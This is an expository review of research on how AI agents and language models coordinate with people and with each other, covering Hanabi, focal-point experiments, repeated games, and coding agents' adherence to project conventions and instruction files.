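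In Hanabi, relabelling the colors raised an agent's average score with unfamiliar self-play partners from 13.09 to 15.40 when the agent had practised with six others. But it lowered scores with partners trained by off-belief learning. Agents that have met many color codes learn that color hints can backfire, so they give fewer of them. Off-belief partners rely on these hints and know the color of about 65% of the cards they play. An agent that prepares for every possible code may therefore withhold hints that its actual partner needs.

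Hammond and colleagues tested only artificial partners, and people don't treat all labels as interchangeable. A person would expect red to mean stop before seeing anyone drive, while an agent trained with relabelled colors has to watch others to learn what red means.

### A common test in Hanabi

These methods are hard to compare because researchers have usually tested them with different partners. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared test for two- and three-player Hanabi. The researchers collected 147,621 games from an online community whose members follow a published set of conventions, and used them to build artificial partners that play like people. They first trained a model to imitate the human games, then used self-play with a penalty for moving away from the imitator's play. Developers can train an agent on 3,079 human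 games that the researchers have released, then register it to play 1,000 games with the artificial partners, which can't be downloaded.

The first two-player results were as follows. A pair of the human-like partners averages 22.76.

| Method | Human games used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with an imitator, full archive | 101,096 | 22.59 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 |
| Practice with an imitator | 1,858 | 19.41 |
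| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 |
| Self-play with a penalty for leaving the imitator | 1,858 | 12.76 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with a description of the conventions | None | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025 | None | 5.43 |
| Imitation alone | 1,858 | 2.12 |

Human data helped a great deal when there was enough of it. An agent that practiced with an imitator trained on the full archive performed almost as well as the human-like partners. When the imitator was trained on less than 2% of those games, the same method did worse than off-belief learning, which used no human games. The penalty method that had worked in Diplomacy did worse still, probably because it depends on the quality of the imitator, and this one scored only 2.12.

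That imitator still predicted people's next moves better than any other agent in the comparison that used only the small archive or no human data. But a few mistakes can ruin a game of Hanabi, and even one can lead to positions that are not in the recordings. An assistant that usually guesses a team's next step correctly could fail in the same way during a long task, where an early error affects the later steps.

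DeepSeek-R1 did poorly in two-player games, but a description of the conventions nearly doubled its score. In three-player games it scored 14.62, slightly more than any other method limited to the small archive or less. However, Dizdarević and colleagues ran only 100 games with it and did not test off-belief learning with three players. In 2026, Chirra and colleagues tested Hanabi agents that did much better with a written description and a bot that follows human conventions.

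The human-like partners only approximate people. In two-player games, they choose the same move as a person 63% of the time, and Dizdarević and colleagues still wanted to test them with real people. They also represent a single community with its own handbook, so an agent that scores well with them has learned to play with people who use that handbook and might confuse a family playing Hanabi for the first time.

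### Forming conventions during a conversation

Some conventions exist only between two people. A user may begin by asking for "the spreadsheet with the project deadlines for the spring launch" and end up calling it "the spring sheet". No archive or handbook contains that name, so an assistant has to learn it during the conversation.

People readily form conventions as they communicate, but earlier research found that language models do not, according to *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025). Hua and colleagues used simple rules to find examples of people or texts settling on conventions, then trained models further on those examples. The training significantly improved the models' performance on two tasks, an interactive one in which people reliably form conventions and one that required models to complete references using a document.

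Shorter messages are useful only if the other person still understands them, and listeners still had trouble understanding GPT-5's brief descriptions of tangrams. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* addresses this by training a model through simulated games in which one model describes a picture and another has to identify it, which requires no additional human data. Conventions formed only when training both rewarded successful descriptions and penalised long ones. Rewarding success alone does not discourage full descriptions, and penalising length alone allows the model to use a name that its listener has never connected with the picture. Human listeners also responded faster to the model trained with both signals.

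## Do language models find the same focal points as people?

An assistant often has no archive, written convention or earlier conversation to consult, so it must guess which choice people would find obvious. Other-play agents can't do this, because they ignore the names of things. Language models learn from text people wrote, so they may know, for example, that Grand Central is the obvious place for strangers to meet in New York. Researchers have asked dozens of models the kind of question Schelling asked his students. Most of these experiments measure whether models agree with one another, not whether they agree with people.

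### Two kinds of agreement

Suppose people choose option *j* with probability *p_j*, and a model chooses it with probability *q_j*. The chances of a match are then:

- Σ *p_j*² for two people;
- Σ *q_j*² for two copies of the model;
- Σ *p_j* *q_j* for a person and the model.

People can often match each other, and copies of an assistant can often match each other, even when people and the assistant rarely match. Suppose each member of a team has a 90% chance of writing a date as DD/MM/YYYY and a 10% chance of writing it as YYYY-MM-DD. Two members then match 82% of the time. If the percentages are reversed for an assistant, two copies of it also match 82% of the time, but a team member and the assistant match only 18% of the time. The team and the assistant would each get the same score on the coordination index, which earlier experimenters used to measure agreement among people.

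### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of models with people in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. They gave more than 20 models the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had asked about 50 people in each of two cities, Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 questions per city. As in the original study, they told the models to pick any option, to guess what a partner had picked, or to coordinate with a partner. They ran each question 90 times, 30 times for each of three random orderings of the options.

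The main results cover seven models that anyone can download: three versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen with 72 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. When the researchers pooled all seven models' answers, they found that the models agreed more than people did under "pick", but that this lead shrank under the other two instructions. The models remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better at guessing and coordinating on the Nottingham ones.

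The researchers also calculated the normalised index, on which random choice scores about 1, separately for two families of models:

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
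| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Within a family, the models did about as well as people in Nottingham, or better. The pooled models probably did worse there because different families chose different options. An assistant that coordinates well with models from its own family may therefore coordinate less well with another company's model.

The table also shows that people hardly agreed when they picked freely, but agreed much more when they had a reason to. The models already agreed without a reason to, and telling them to coordinate increased their agreement only a little.

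### Where people and models choose differently

The models' answers to individual Nottingham questions explain more than the averages do:

| Options | People's usual choice when predicting or matching a partner | What models tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Split between two options |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Choose whichever came first |
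| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing, a trophy | Money | Choose chocolate when coordinating |
| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000 | Often choose 1979, the only prime number |

On the question about prizes, people scored 4.33 out of 5 when trying to match a partner, so 87% of pairs would give the same answer. The models scored 2.71 when trying to match, slightly less than the 2.80 they scored with no partner.

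The question about places shows that models can score as well as people without choosing the same answer. Aharon and colleagues told the models to choose the option most unlike the others. The models then mostly chose Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States, and scored 2.86 when coordinating. People scored 2.88 by choosing Florida. If three quarters of each group made its favorite choice and the rest spread evenly over the other options, the scores would be close to these. Two people would then match 58% of the time, as would two models. A person and a model would match about 11% of the time, less than the 20% they would get by choosing at random.

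Ontario is a defensible choice, since Dutch participants used the same odd-one-out rule when they coordinated on Mannheim. But participants in Nottingham chose famous places, and the list alone doesn't show whether the person a model is dealing with will choose the odd one out or a famous place.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 sort the answers by whether each stood out as the only one with some property, the only one without it, the most extreme, or the most central. In Nottingham, people used most of these principles, while GPT-oss-120B strongly favored central options. In Amsterdam, the model's choices were spread more evenly across them. These categories depend on a language model's judgment of what makes an option central, so they are weaker evidence than the choices themselves.

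The basic instructions also told each model that its partner was another language model, so a model that didn't choose people's favorites wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

### More reasoning and different instructions

Users can set GPT-oss to reason for a short, medium or long time before it answers. Longer reasoning did not improve its agreement and sometimes reduced it. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. Choosing the first option does not help it match a partner who sees the list in a different order.

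Aharon and colleagues had more success with an instruction they call "culture". In the coordination task, it told the model that it and its human partner were both from Nottingham, or both from Amsterdam, and asked it to choose what the two of them would like as people from that city. On the Amsterdam questions, this raised Qwen's coordination score from 1.92 to 2.80 and Llama's from 2.24 to 2.59. The gains on the Nottingham questions were smaller, from 2.14 to 2.31 for Qwen and from 2.50 to 2.66 for Llama. With this instruction, the models' pooled results matched or exceeded people's. Describing the principles that make an option stand out, or telling models to choose the most distinctive option, had little effect.

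The culture instruction also moved some answers closer to the ones people gave. When the options were times of the week, the models chose Saturday night in nearly every run. But the instruction didn't help with Florida, and it sometimes led models to use knowledge that most people wouldn't think of. On the question about years, GPT-oss-120B with long reasoning often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year. It also chose red from a list of colors because that is the club's color. An assistant told to follow a team's habits could make a similar mistake by relying on a fact about the company that nobody on the team remembers.

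The experiment can't show which part of the instruction helped, because the new instruction both named the city and replaced the artificial partner with a human one. In practice, an assistant could easily use both kinds of information, since it usually knows that a person will read its work and often knows where that person is.

### Putting people and a model in one group

One of the paper's tests comes closer to measuring agreement between people and a model. The researchers took 50 answers from people, 50 from GPT-oss-120B, and 50 from a mixture of the two, then compared the mixed group's index with that of people alone. These were the changes when the task was to coordinate:

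| Instruction to the model | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | −0.54 | −0.87 |
| Choose the most distinctive option | +0.01 | −1.04 |
| Use the listed principles | −0.06 | −0.66 |
| Culture | −0.09 | −0.49 |

With better instructions, the model disrupted the group less, but it never raised the group's agreement by more than a hundredth of a point.

These figures understate the problem, because many pairs in a mixed group consist of two people or two model answers. If the mixture is half and half, its index is roughly

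¼*P* + ¼*M* + ½*X*,

where *P* is the index for two people, *M* is the index for two model answers, and *X* is the index for a person and a model. In Nottingham, people's average index was 2.18, so adding the model with basic instructions brought it down to about 1.31. *M* can't be much below 1, the value for evenly spread answers. *X* is therefore at most about 1.03, which means that a person and the model matched no more often than chance. If the model agreed with itself as well as Qwen did, *X* would be only about half the chance rate.

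With the culture instruction, *X* could be well above chance, but the change in the group's index isn't enough to show whether it was. An experimenter could settle this by reporting how often a model's answer matches a person's.

### A bargaining game and a search for missing hikers

GPT-oss-120B did much better with people in the Bargaining Table, a game with a partial conflict of interest. Two players have squares on a 9 × 9 board with several numbered disks. Each player separately assigns every disk to themselves or the other player. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value.

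Aharon and colleagues scored the model's assignments against choices that Mizrahi and colleagues had recorded from 93 students. They made the same calculation for students paired with one another and for simple rules paired with students:

| First player, paired with students | First player's total | Students' total | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
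| Rule: give each disk to the nearest player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Rule: claim every disk | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

GPT-oss-120B behaved much like the rule that gives each disk to the nearest player. Both players can see the distances on the board no matter where they grew up, which may be why the model did much better here than with Florida and Ontario.

The model's size mainly affected its partners' scores. Students averaged 18.8 points with GPT-oss-20B and 32.0 with the larger GPT-oss-120B, although each model earned about 28.5. A developer who looked only at the model's own score would miss this difference. Longer reasoning again did not improve the results.

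The researchers then asked whether thinking about focal points could help find lost people. For each of 65 real incidents in which hikers had gone missing, they gave a model a terrain map marked with the point where the search began and had it predict where the hiker would be. They compared a basic instruction with four others that told the model to consider how people move and which places stand out.

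Over all 65 incidents, the best of the four instructions reduced the average error by only 11 meters. It helped more when searchers had found the hiker near a salient feature such as a trail junction, a road or a lake. Two models classified the incidents separately, and GPT-5.5 was much less strict than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview:

| Incidents | Number | Average error, basic instruction | Average error, best focal-point instruction |
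|---|---|---|---|
| Near a salient feature, according to GPT-5.5 | 36 | 2,580 m | 2,410 m |
| Near a salient feature, according to Gemini | 19 | 3,086 m | 2,882 m |

The improvement is about 7% in each case and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0048 and p = 0.0257), but these results are for the best of four instructions. In the other incidents, the focal-point instructions usually made predictions worse.

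A search team could not use this result directly, because the two models classified the incidents by where each hiker was found. The task also differs from a coordination problem, since a lost hiker may not be trying to guess where anyone will look. Still, the result shows the risk of always choosing what stands out, because an instruction to find the obvious place helps only if the other person went there.

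### Shared habits or reasoning about a partner

Models that agree may be predicting each other's choices, or they may just have the same habits. Readers of a forum post, *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, argued about this after its author tested five reasoning models from different companies: GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The author gave them 75 short prompts, such as "An island", and told each model it would earn a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer, so the highest possible score was four points per prompt.

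All five models answered "7" to "A number between 1 and 10" and "pond" to "A minor lake", which is a less obvious choice. But GPT-5, the best of the five, averaged only 1.84 points, and the others averaged between 1.64 and 1.71. These scores mean that two models matched 43% of the time on average. Some answers were poor guesses about what others would choose. Grok 4 named itself when the prompt was "An AI model", and answered "llama" to "An animal" while the others chose "dog" or "cat".

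One commenter argued that the agreement reflected "shared bias, not mutual reasoning". The author replied that the models clearly understood the game, and quoted a passage in which Claude looked for an answer that other AI models would choose. This is weak evidence, because a model can describe the game correctly and then give the answer it would have given anyway. To separate the two explanations, the author needed to run the same prompts without asking the models to match, a baseline the author acknowledged would be interesting. The experiment also had no human comparison group, so we can't tell from the scores whether people would have done better.

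Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, ran this control with 16 models and 301 people in the United States. Their 12 questions asked for an example of something, such as a city, a color or a positive number. One group of people simply named one, a second earned money for matching a partner, and a third earned money for differing from a partner. The models received similar instructions without the money. These were the average rates of agreement:

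| Pair | No goal | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The commenter was right that much of the agreement comes from shared habits. Different models agreed 36% of the time without trying, more often than people who were paid to match. When the researchers told the models to think thoroughly but gave them no goal, agreement fell to 26%, half the rate for models that were trying to match.

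Shared habits can't explain the rest, because the models changed their answers to suit the goal. The number 1 made up 5.8% of answers when they just had to name a positive number, but 78.8% when they had to match. The letter E, the most common in English text, rose from fifth place to about half of all answers. Telling the models to differ also cut agreement between copies by more than half.

When the goal was to match, agreement between copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 61% to 85%, but agreement between copies of Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 89% to 79%. Ballestero and colleagues also had another model classify the written reasoning. The share that considered a partner's likely choice, or looked for a uniquely obvious answer, rose by 68 percentage points when the goal was to match, but agreement between copies rose by only 14 points. A model's explanation of its strategy is therefore a poor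 guide to how well the strategy works.

The experiment paired people only with people and models only with models, and the two groups' most common answers sometimes differed. When asked to name the same professional athlete as their partner, people most often chose Michael Jordan (28%), while the models most often chose LeBron James (37%). Agreement rates barely changed when the researchers told the models that their partner was "another person". But these rates still measure how often copies of a model gave the same answer, so they don't show whether a person would have given it too.

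### Newer models and conventions that seem natural

The models in the previous experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested several later models on nine small games. One was the cat-and-dog game, in which Alice can signal the animal to Bob with a light or give up 5 points to let him see it. In this version, Bob can also decline to guess and earn 0.5. Letting Bob see the animal is still Alice's best choice when he is a stranger.

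Models from different companies averaged well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed by paying. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro chose "cat" as the light's meaning, although it wrote that there was no inherent reason for this. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "dog" to be the natural meaning. Both models treated a private convention as one that anybody would share, as self-play agents do.

Changing only the wording also changed how the models played. Some GPT models paid to show Bob the animal more often when the signal was a red or blue light than when it was a light that was on or off. Other models' choices shifted when the researchers translated the rules into German. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy made it much more willing to rely on the light, and it paid about 5% of the time instead of about 75%. But it turned the light on for both animals, so Bob couldn't use the light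 to tell them apart.

More capable models were not reliably better. The fairly small Qwen3-14B usually found the safe solution, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking usually didn't. Longer reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pay more often, but led some smaller models to pay less often. GPT-5.6 Sol paid far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

Language models do have an advantage when words or visible features suggest the right answer. They did as well as people, and used the same strategies, in the game of numbers and letters in which students hint at a card by showing a similar one. Other-play agents had done little better than chance in that game. The models still made occasional mistakes that people probably wouldn't, and they were playing with other models, not people. When models wrote a complete program for playing instead of choosing each move, the programs used arbitrary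 rules such as alphabetical order.

Alphabetical order can itself fail between languages. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but the German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

A label can also point to a different option from the one with the best reward, just as a team's usual date format may not be the clearest one. In another of the games, one lever gave a slightly higher reward than the others, and a big red arrow pointed to a different lever. Players could coordinate by all choosing the higher reward or by all following the arrow. Gemini 3 Pro's programs reliably chose the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5's programs followed the arrow in all six runs.

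Hayler and colleagues gave every model the same short set of principles for avoiding choices that relied on arbitrary conventions. The models then consistently paid to show the animal in the cat-and-dog game. Across the nine games, the principles reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. They also made the models too cautious in games where partners could have formed a convention as they played. Like other-play, this approach rules out even the arbitrary conventions that people use.

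### Taking turns

Partners who meet repeatedly can learn from each other's choices, so they depend less on what stands out at the start. People often coordinate by taking turns. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested this in ten-round games with GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B.

In the Battle of the Sexes game, both players earn nothing unless they choose the same option. One match pays the first player 10 points and the second player 7, and the other match pays the reverse. The researchers paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the options, as people often do. GPT-4 chose its own favorite every time, so it matched in half of the rounds and averaged 5 points. It would have averaged 8.5 if it had followed the program's pattern.

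GPT-4 could recognize the pattern. When researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move, it did so correctly from the fifth round onwards. When it observed the same game instead of playing, it predicted correctly from the third round. When the researchers had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate from the fifth round, and its rate of matching its partner rose from 50% to 80%.

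The change also helped when the model played with people. In one experiment, 195 participants each played ten rounds with either ordinary GPT-4 or the version that predicted first. The researchers had told them that their partner might be a person or an AI. Participants matched more often with the version that predicted first and scored 0.74 points higher on average (p < 0.001). They were also more likely to think that it was human. Unlike most of the experiments above, this one directly measured coordination between people and a model.

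GPT-4 and the other models in that study are now old. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 38 games. Their coordination rates were fairly similar, ranging from 62% to 85%, while their rates of cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. The coordination rates are averages over several games, so they can't show whether the models have learned to take turns. The models played only with other models and fixed strategies, not with people.

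### Adjusting to a group

Success in longer games depends on what the partners need to know about each other. The benchmark *LLM-Coordination* (2023) tested language-model agents in established cooperative games, including Overcooked and Hanabi. According to the summary of its results in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026), the models matched or outperformed agents trained by reinforcement learning in Overcooked, even with unfamiliar partners, but did worse in Hanabi. An Overcooked player can learn a lot from the state of the kitchen, while a Hanabi player has to work out why a partner gave a particular hint.

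Maini and colleagues compared groups of models with groups of people in a game that gives players even less information. Between 2 and 17 players each submit a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, all players learn either whether the total was too high or too low, or exactly how far off it was. They can't communicate or see one another's numbers, and the game ends after 15 rounds if they haven't succeeded.

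The human results came from an experiment published in 2011. The researchers gave groups of models the same targets and group sizes, and told them to reason step by step. The table shows the average number of rounds:

| Players | 2–3 players, exact error | 2–3 players, direction only | 10–17 players, exact error | 10–17 players, direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.34 | 9.29 | 11.05 | 12.85 |
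| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.37 | 6.72 | 12.85 | 13.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 5.02 | 6.65 | 12.00 | 12.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.98 | 8.09 | 15.00 | 14.60 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.34 | 7.21 | 14.75 | 14.10 |

In small groups, the models were faster than people when they learned only the direction of the error. But people made much better use of the exact error, which halved the time they needed in small groups. Several of the models did worse with this extra information.

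Every player sees the same error, but nobody knows who should correct it. If three players learn that the total is 30 too low and each adds 30, the total ends up 60 too high. On average, groups of people corrected about 77% of the error at each step, while groups of models corrected about 139% and so kept overshooting the target. People also improved over successive games, but the models mostly did not.

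In the largest groups, 19% of human players kept the same number throughout a game with exact feedback, which left fewer people to coordinate, but no model ever did this. Copies of the same model often behaved alike and sometimes submitted identical numbers, but mixing different models did not improve coordination. In small groups with exact feedback, mixed groups took 13.82 rounds, longer than groups of any single model. The players needed to divide the work, and having different habits did not help them decide who should keep the same number.

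## What do unfamiliar conventions cost in software and other everyday work?

Clashing conventions lower the score in a game, but their harm is harder to see in everyday work, because a file that doesn't follow a team's conventions may still function. The best evidence comes from software, because developers write down many of their projects' conventions and often review changes before accepting them.

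### What a code base's conventions are for

Developers who share a code base, the files that make up a program, have to make many choices that don't affect whether the program runs: how to name functions, how to divide code between files, what to do when an operation fails, how to write tests, and which libraries to use. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents in established company code bases, uses a similar list and keeps it separate from the score for whether the code works.

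Suppose every function that reads from a project's database has a name starting with "fetch", and an assistant adds one called "load_customer". The program works, but six months later, a developer who wants to put a time limit on every database request searches for "fetch" and misses the new function. Unusual error handling can do more damage. If the project's other functions stop with an error when the database is down, but the new one returns an empty list, the rest of the program will run as if there were no customers. An unfamiliar library, even one that works well, is one more thing for the team to learn and keep up to date.

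Many of these conventions are arbitrary, as Lewis's account requires. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, collected 823 mandatory rules from the documentation of 12 open-source projects. Django, a popular tool for building websites, requires an issue number in the message that accompanies each saved change, while Flask, another such tool, forbids one. Only 12 of the 823 rules closely resembled a rule in another project, so an agent can't learn one project's rules by studying the others.

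In another example from Dang and colleagues, an agent working on Django tested a true-or-false value with a command called assertTrue, although Django's guidelines tell contributors to use assertIs. Both commands would have given the same result in that test, and the agent's code passed every automated check, but a reviewer who knew the guidelines would still have asked for a change.

### Would maintainers accept working code?

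METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automated tests with human review. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the project developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and judged none ready to merge.

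Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other quality problems. One didn't do its main job correctly despite passing. Only some of these faults break conventions. Formatting problems often do, because the code doesn't match the project's other files, but code without tests is unfinished in almost any project.

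METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a change that had passed the tests. That is about a third of the 1.3 hours the developers averaged when they did the tasks themselves. The estimate is rough because it comes from four changes and from people who had not written the original code. It also covers every fault, so it doesn't show how long it would take to fix the conventions alone.

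For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests for three projects and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each one. The agents used five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would therefore score 50%.

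On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the pass rate on automated tests. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

Maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't do its job, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Low quality included both long-winded code and failure to follow the project's standards. Maintainers cited all three reasons, so conventions explain only part of the gap. Conventions can account for more of it as models make fewer plain errors. Acceptance barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality.

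METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. But each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems.

### Breaking a rule or making an error

Newer benchmarks directly measure whether agents follow conventions. Dang and colleagues wrote a small program to check each of their 823 rules, then had agents complete 500 tasks from start to finish, including writing the message and description that accompany a change. They tested four models, each in two agent programs. The models produced working code in 75% to 94% of tasks but broke 43% of the rules that applied.

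The researchers had told the agents where to find each project's documentation. In a second version of the test, they put all the rules in one file and told the agents to read it. Compliance rose by about nine points. The gains differed greatly between kinds of rule, as these results for one of the agent programs show:

| Kind of rule | Followed when agents had to find the rules | Followed when agents had a file of rules |
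|---|---|---|
| Style of the programming language | 84% | 86% |
| Tests | 71% | 75% |
| Saving changes and describing them | 63% | 90% |
| Code quality | 42% | 54% |
| Pull requests and releases | 40% | 59% |
| Use of AI in contributions | 21% | 31% |

Models are trained on a great deal of public code, so instructions that repeat a programming language's usual style help them little. They can't guess whether a project uses issue numbers in its messages, but they mostly follow that convention once told. In the version without the file, agents tried to open the documentation in only 29% of runs and got text from it in 13%.

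Many projects require contributors to disclose that they used AI. The agents usually failed to do so even when they were shown the rule, so ignorance doesn't explain the result in the last row.

Two human reviewers accepted 87% of a sample of the checking programs, so some of the recorded breaches may not be real. The main results also include no human contributors, so they don't show how often people break the same rules. If people regularly ignore a rule, it isn't a convention in Lewis's sense, and an agent that breaks it may not surprise anyone.

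He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, separate conventions from errors more clearly. They identified 160 norms in six Python projects and divided them into two groups. Behavioral norms concern what the program does, such as staying compatible with older versions. Contribution norms concern what should come with a change: tests, documentation, an entry in the project's list of changes, and a consistent style. Three models, all without extra guidance, attempted 121 tasks:

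| Model | Behavioral norms met | Contribution norms met | Tasks that passed functional tests | Tasks that passed and met every norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 34% | 60% | 3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95% | 32% | 45% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 88% | 25% | 31% | 1% |

In one task, Qwen added an option to Jinja, a tool for generating web pages. Its code passed all 171 functional checks, and it also wrote tests and updated the documentation inside the code. But it left out the entry that Jinja's guide requires in the list of changes, so users who read that list to decide whether to upgrade would not learn about the new option.

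Conventions can also protect against errors. Tiktoken, a program that splits text into pieces for language models, repairs certain malformed characters before processing them. DeepSeek added a new way to process text but left out this repair. Its code passed all 18 functional checks, which didn't include such characters. The existing code and a comment beside it showed the convention, but no test enforced it.

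All three models were low-cost versions, and stronger ones may do better. He and colleagues also built a program that compiled a guide from each project's files. Giving the models this guide raised their compliance with contribution norms to only 33% to 49%.

### Writing the conventions down for agents

Developers now commonly add a file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that tells coding agents how to work in a project. Agents load it at the start of each session. The file resembles the written Hanabi conventions that helped language-model agents play much better.

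Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such files. With the developers' files, the share of tasks solved was 2.4 percentage points higher on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Model-generated files did not help and increased the cost of running the agents by more than 20%.

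The agents did follow instructions about which tools to use. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. A task counted as solved if the code passed its tests, so an agent would get no credit for naming a function correctly. The files may therefore have helped in ways the success rate didn't measure. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using the files for practices that are unusual or specific to a project.

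In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of instructions in real projects. They collected 621 instruction files and 6,541 sets of changes agents made while those files were in effect. A language model wrote scripts to check whether the agents had complied. The researchers could check 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant change.

On average, agents complied with an instruction 60% of the time, but few instructions were close to that average. Agents followed 54% of the instructions in every relevant change and 37% in none. They followed instructions about how to write the code more often than instructions about testing.

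These figures are uncertain. Half of the instructions had three relevant changes or fewer, so many of the perfect and zero scores rest on very little evidence. When one of the researchers inspected 94 scripts, only 71% checked the instruction correctly. Some treated an example in the file as a strict requirement, which makes agents look less compliant than they were. Others recorded compliance whenever they found no evidence either way. Still, agents either always or never followed 86% of the instructions that had at least five relevant changes. A team can therefore often tell from a few changes which instructions also need an automatic check.

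### When an update changes what people have learned

People also learn which of the assistant's answers to check and how to phrase requests, and an update can make that knowledge wrong.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had participants inspect simulated products for defects with the help of an AI system. Participants could accept the system's recommendation or work out the answer themselves, and with practice they learned which kinds of product the system got wrong. An update that made the system more accurate could still make the person and system together perform worse, because the updated system made errors where people had learned to trust it.

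For example, suppose a system is right about 80 of 100 products and wrong about the 20 small blue ones. An inspector who has learned this checks the small blue products by hand, accepts the system's other 80 recommendations, and gets all 100 right. After an update, the system is right about 85 products, but ten of its 15 errors are among the products the inspector accepts without checking. Until the inspector notices, the team gets only 90 right.

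Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as

C = (cases that both the old and the new system get right) / (cases that the old system got right).

In the example, the old system got 80 products right and the new one still gets 70 of those right, so compatibility is 70/80, or 87.5%. Accuracy and compatibility can move in opposite directions. On three high-stakes classification tasks, ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates. The researchers then added a penalty for new errors, much as the Diplomacy researchers penalized agents for moving away from human play. A developer can adjust the size of the penalty to control how much accuracy to give up for compatibility.

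In research on language models, a negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) measures the share of the old model's correct answers that flip, which is 1 − C. It found no single signal that reliably identified which answers would flip, so users can't easily tell which ones to check. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports negative flips in models that judge the relevance of documents, even when the new versions' overall scores improved. How often the flips happened depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

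The risk is greater for requirements that users never stated. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compares successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on many requirements, with and without stating each one in the prompt. When the prompt left a requirement out, performance fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. A team that had always received skimmable reports would have had no reason to ask for them.

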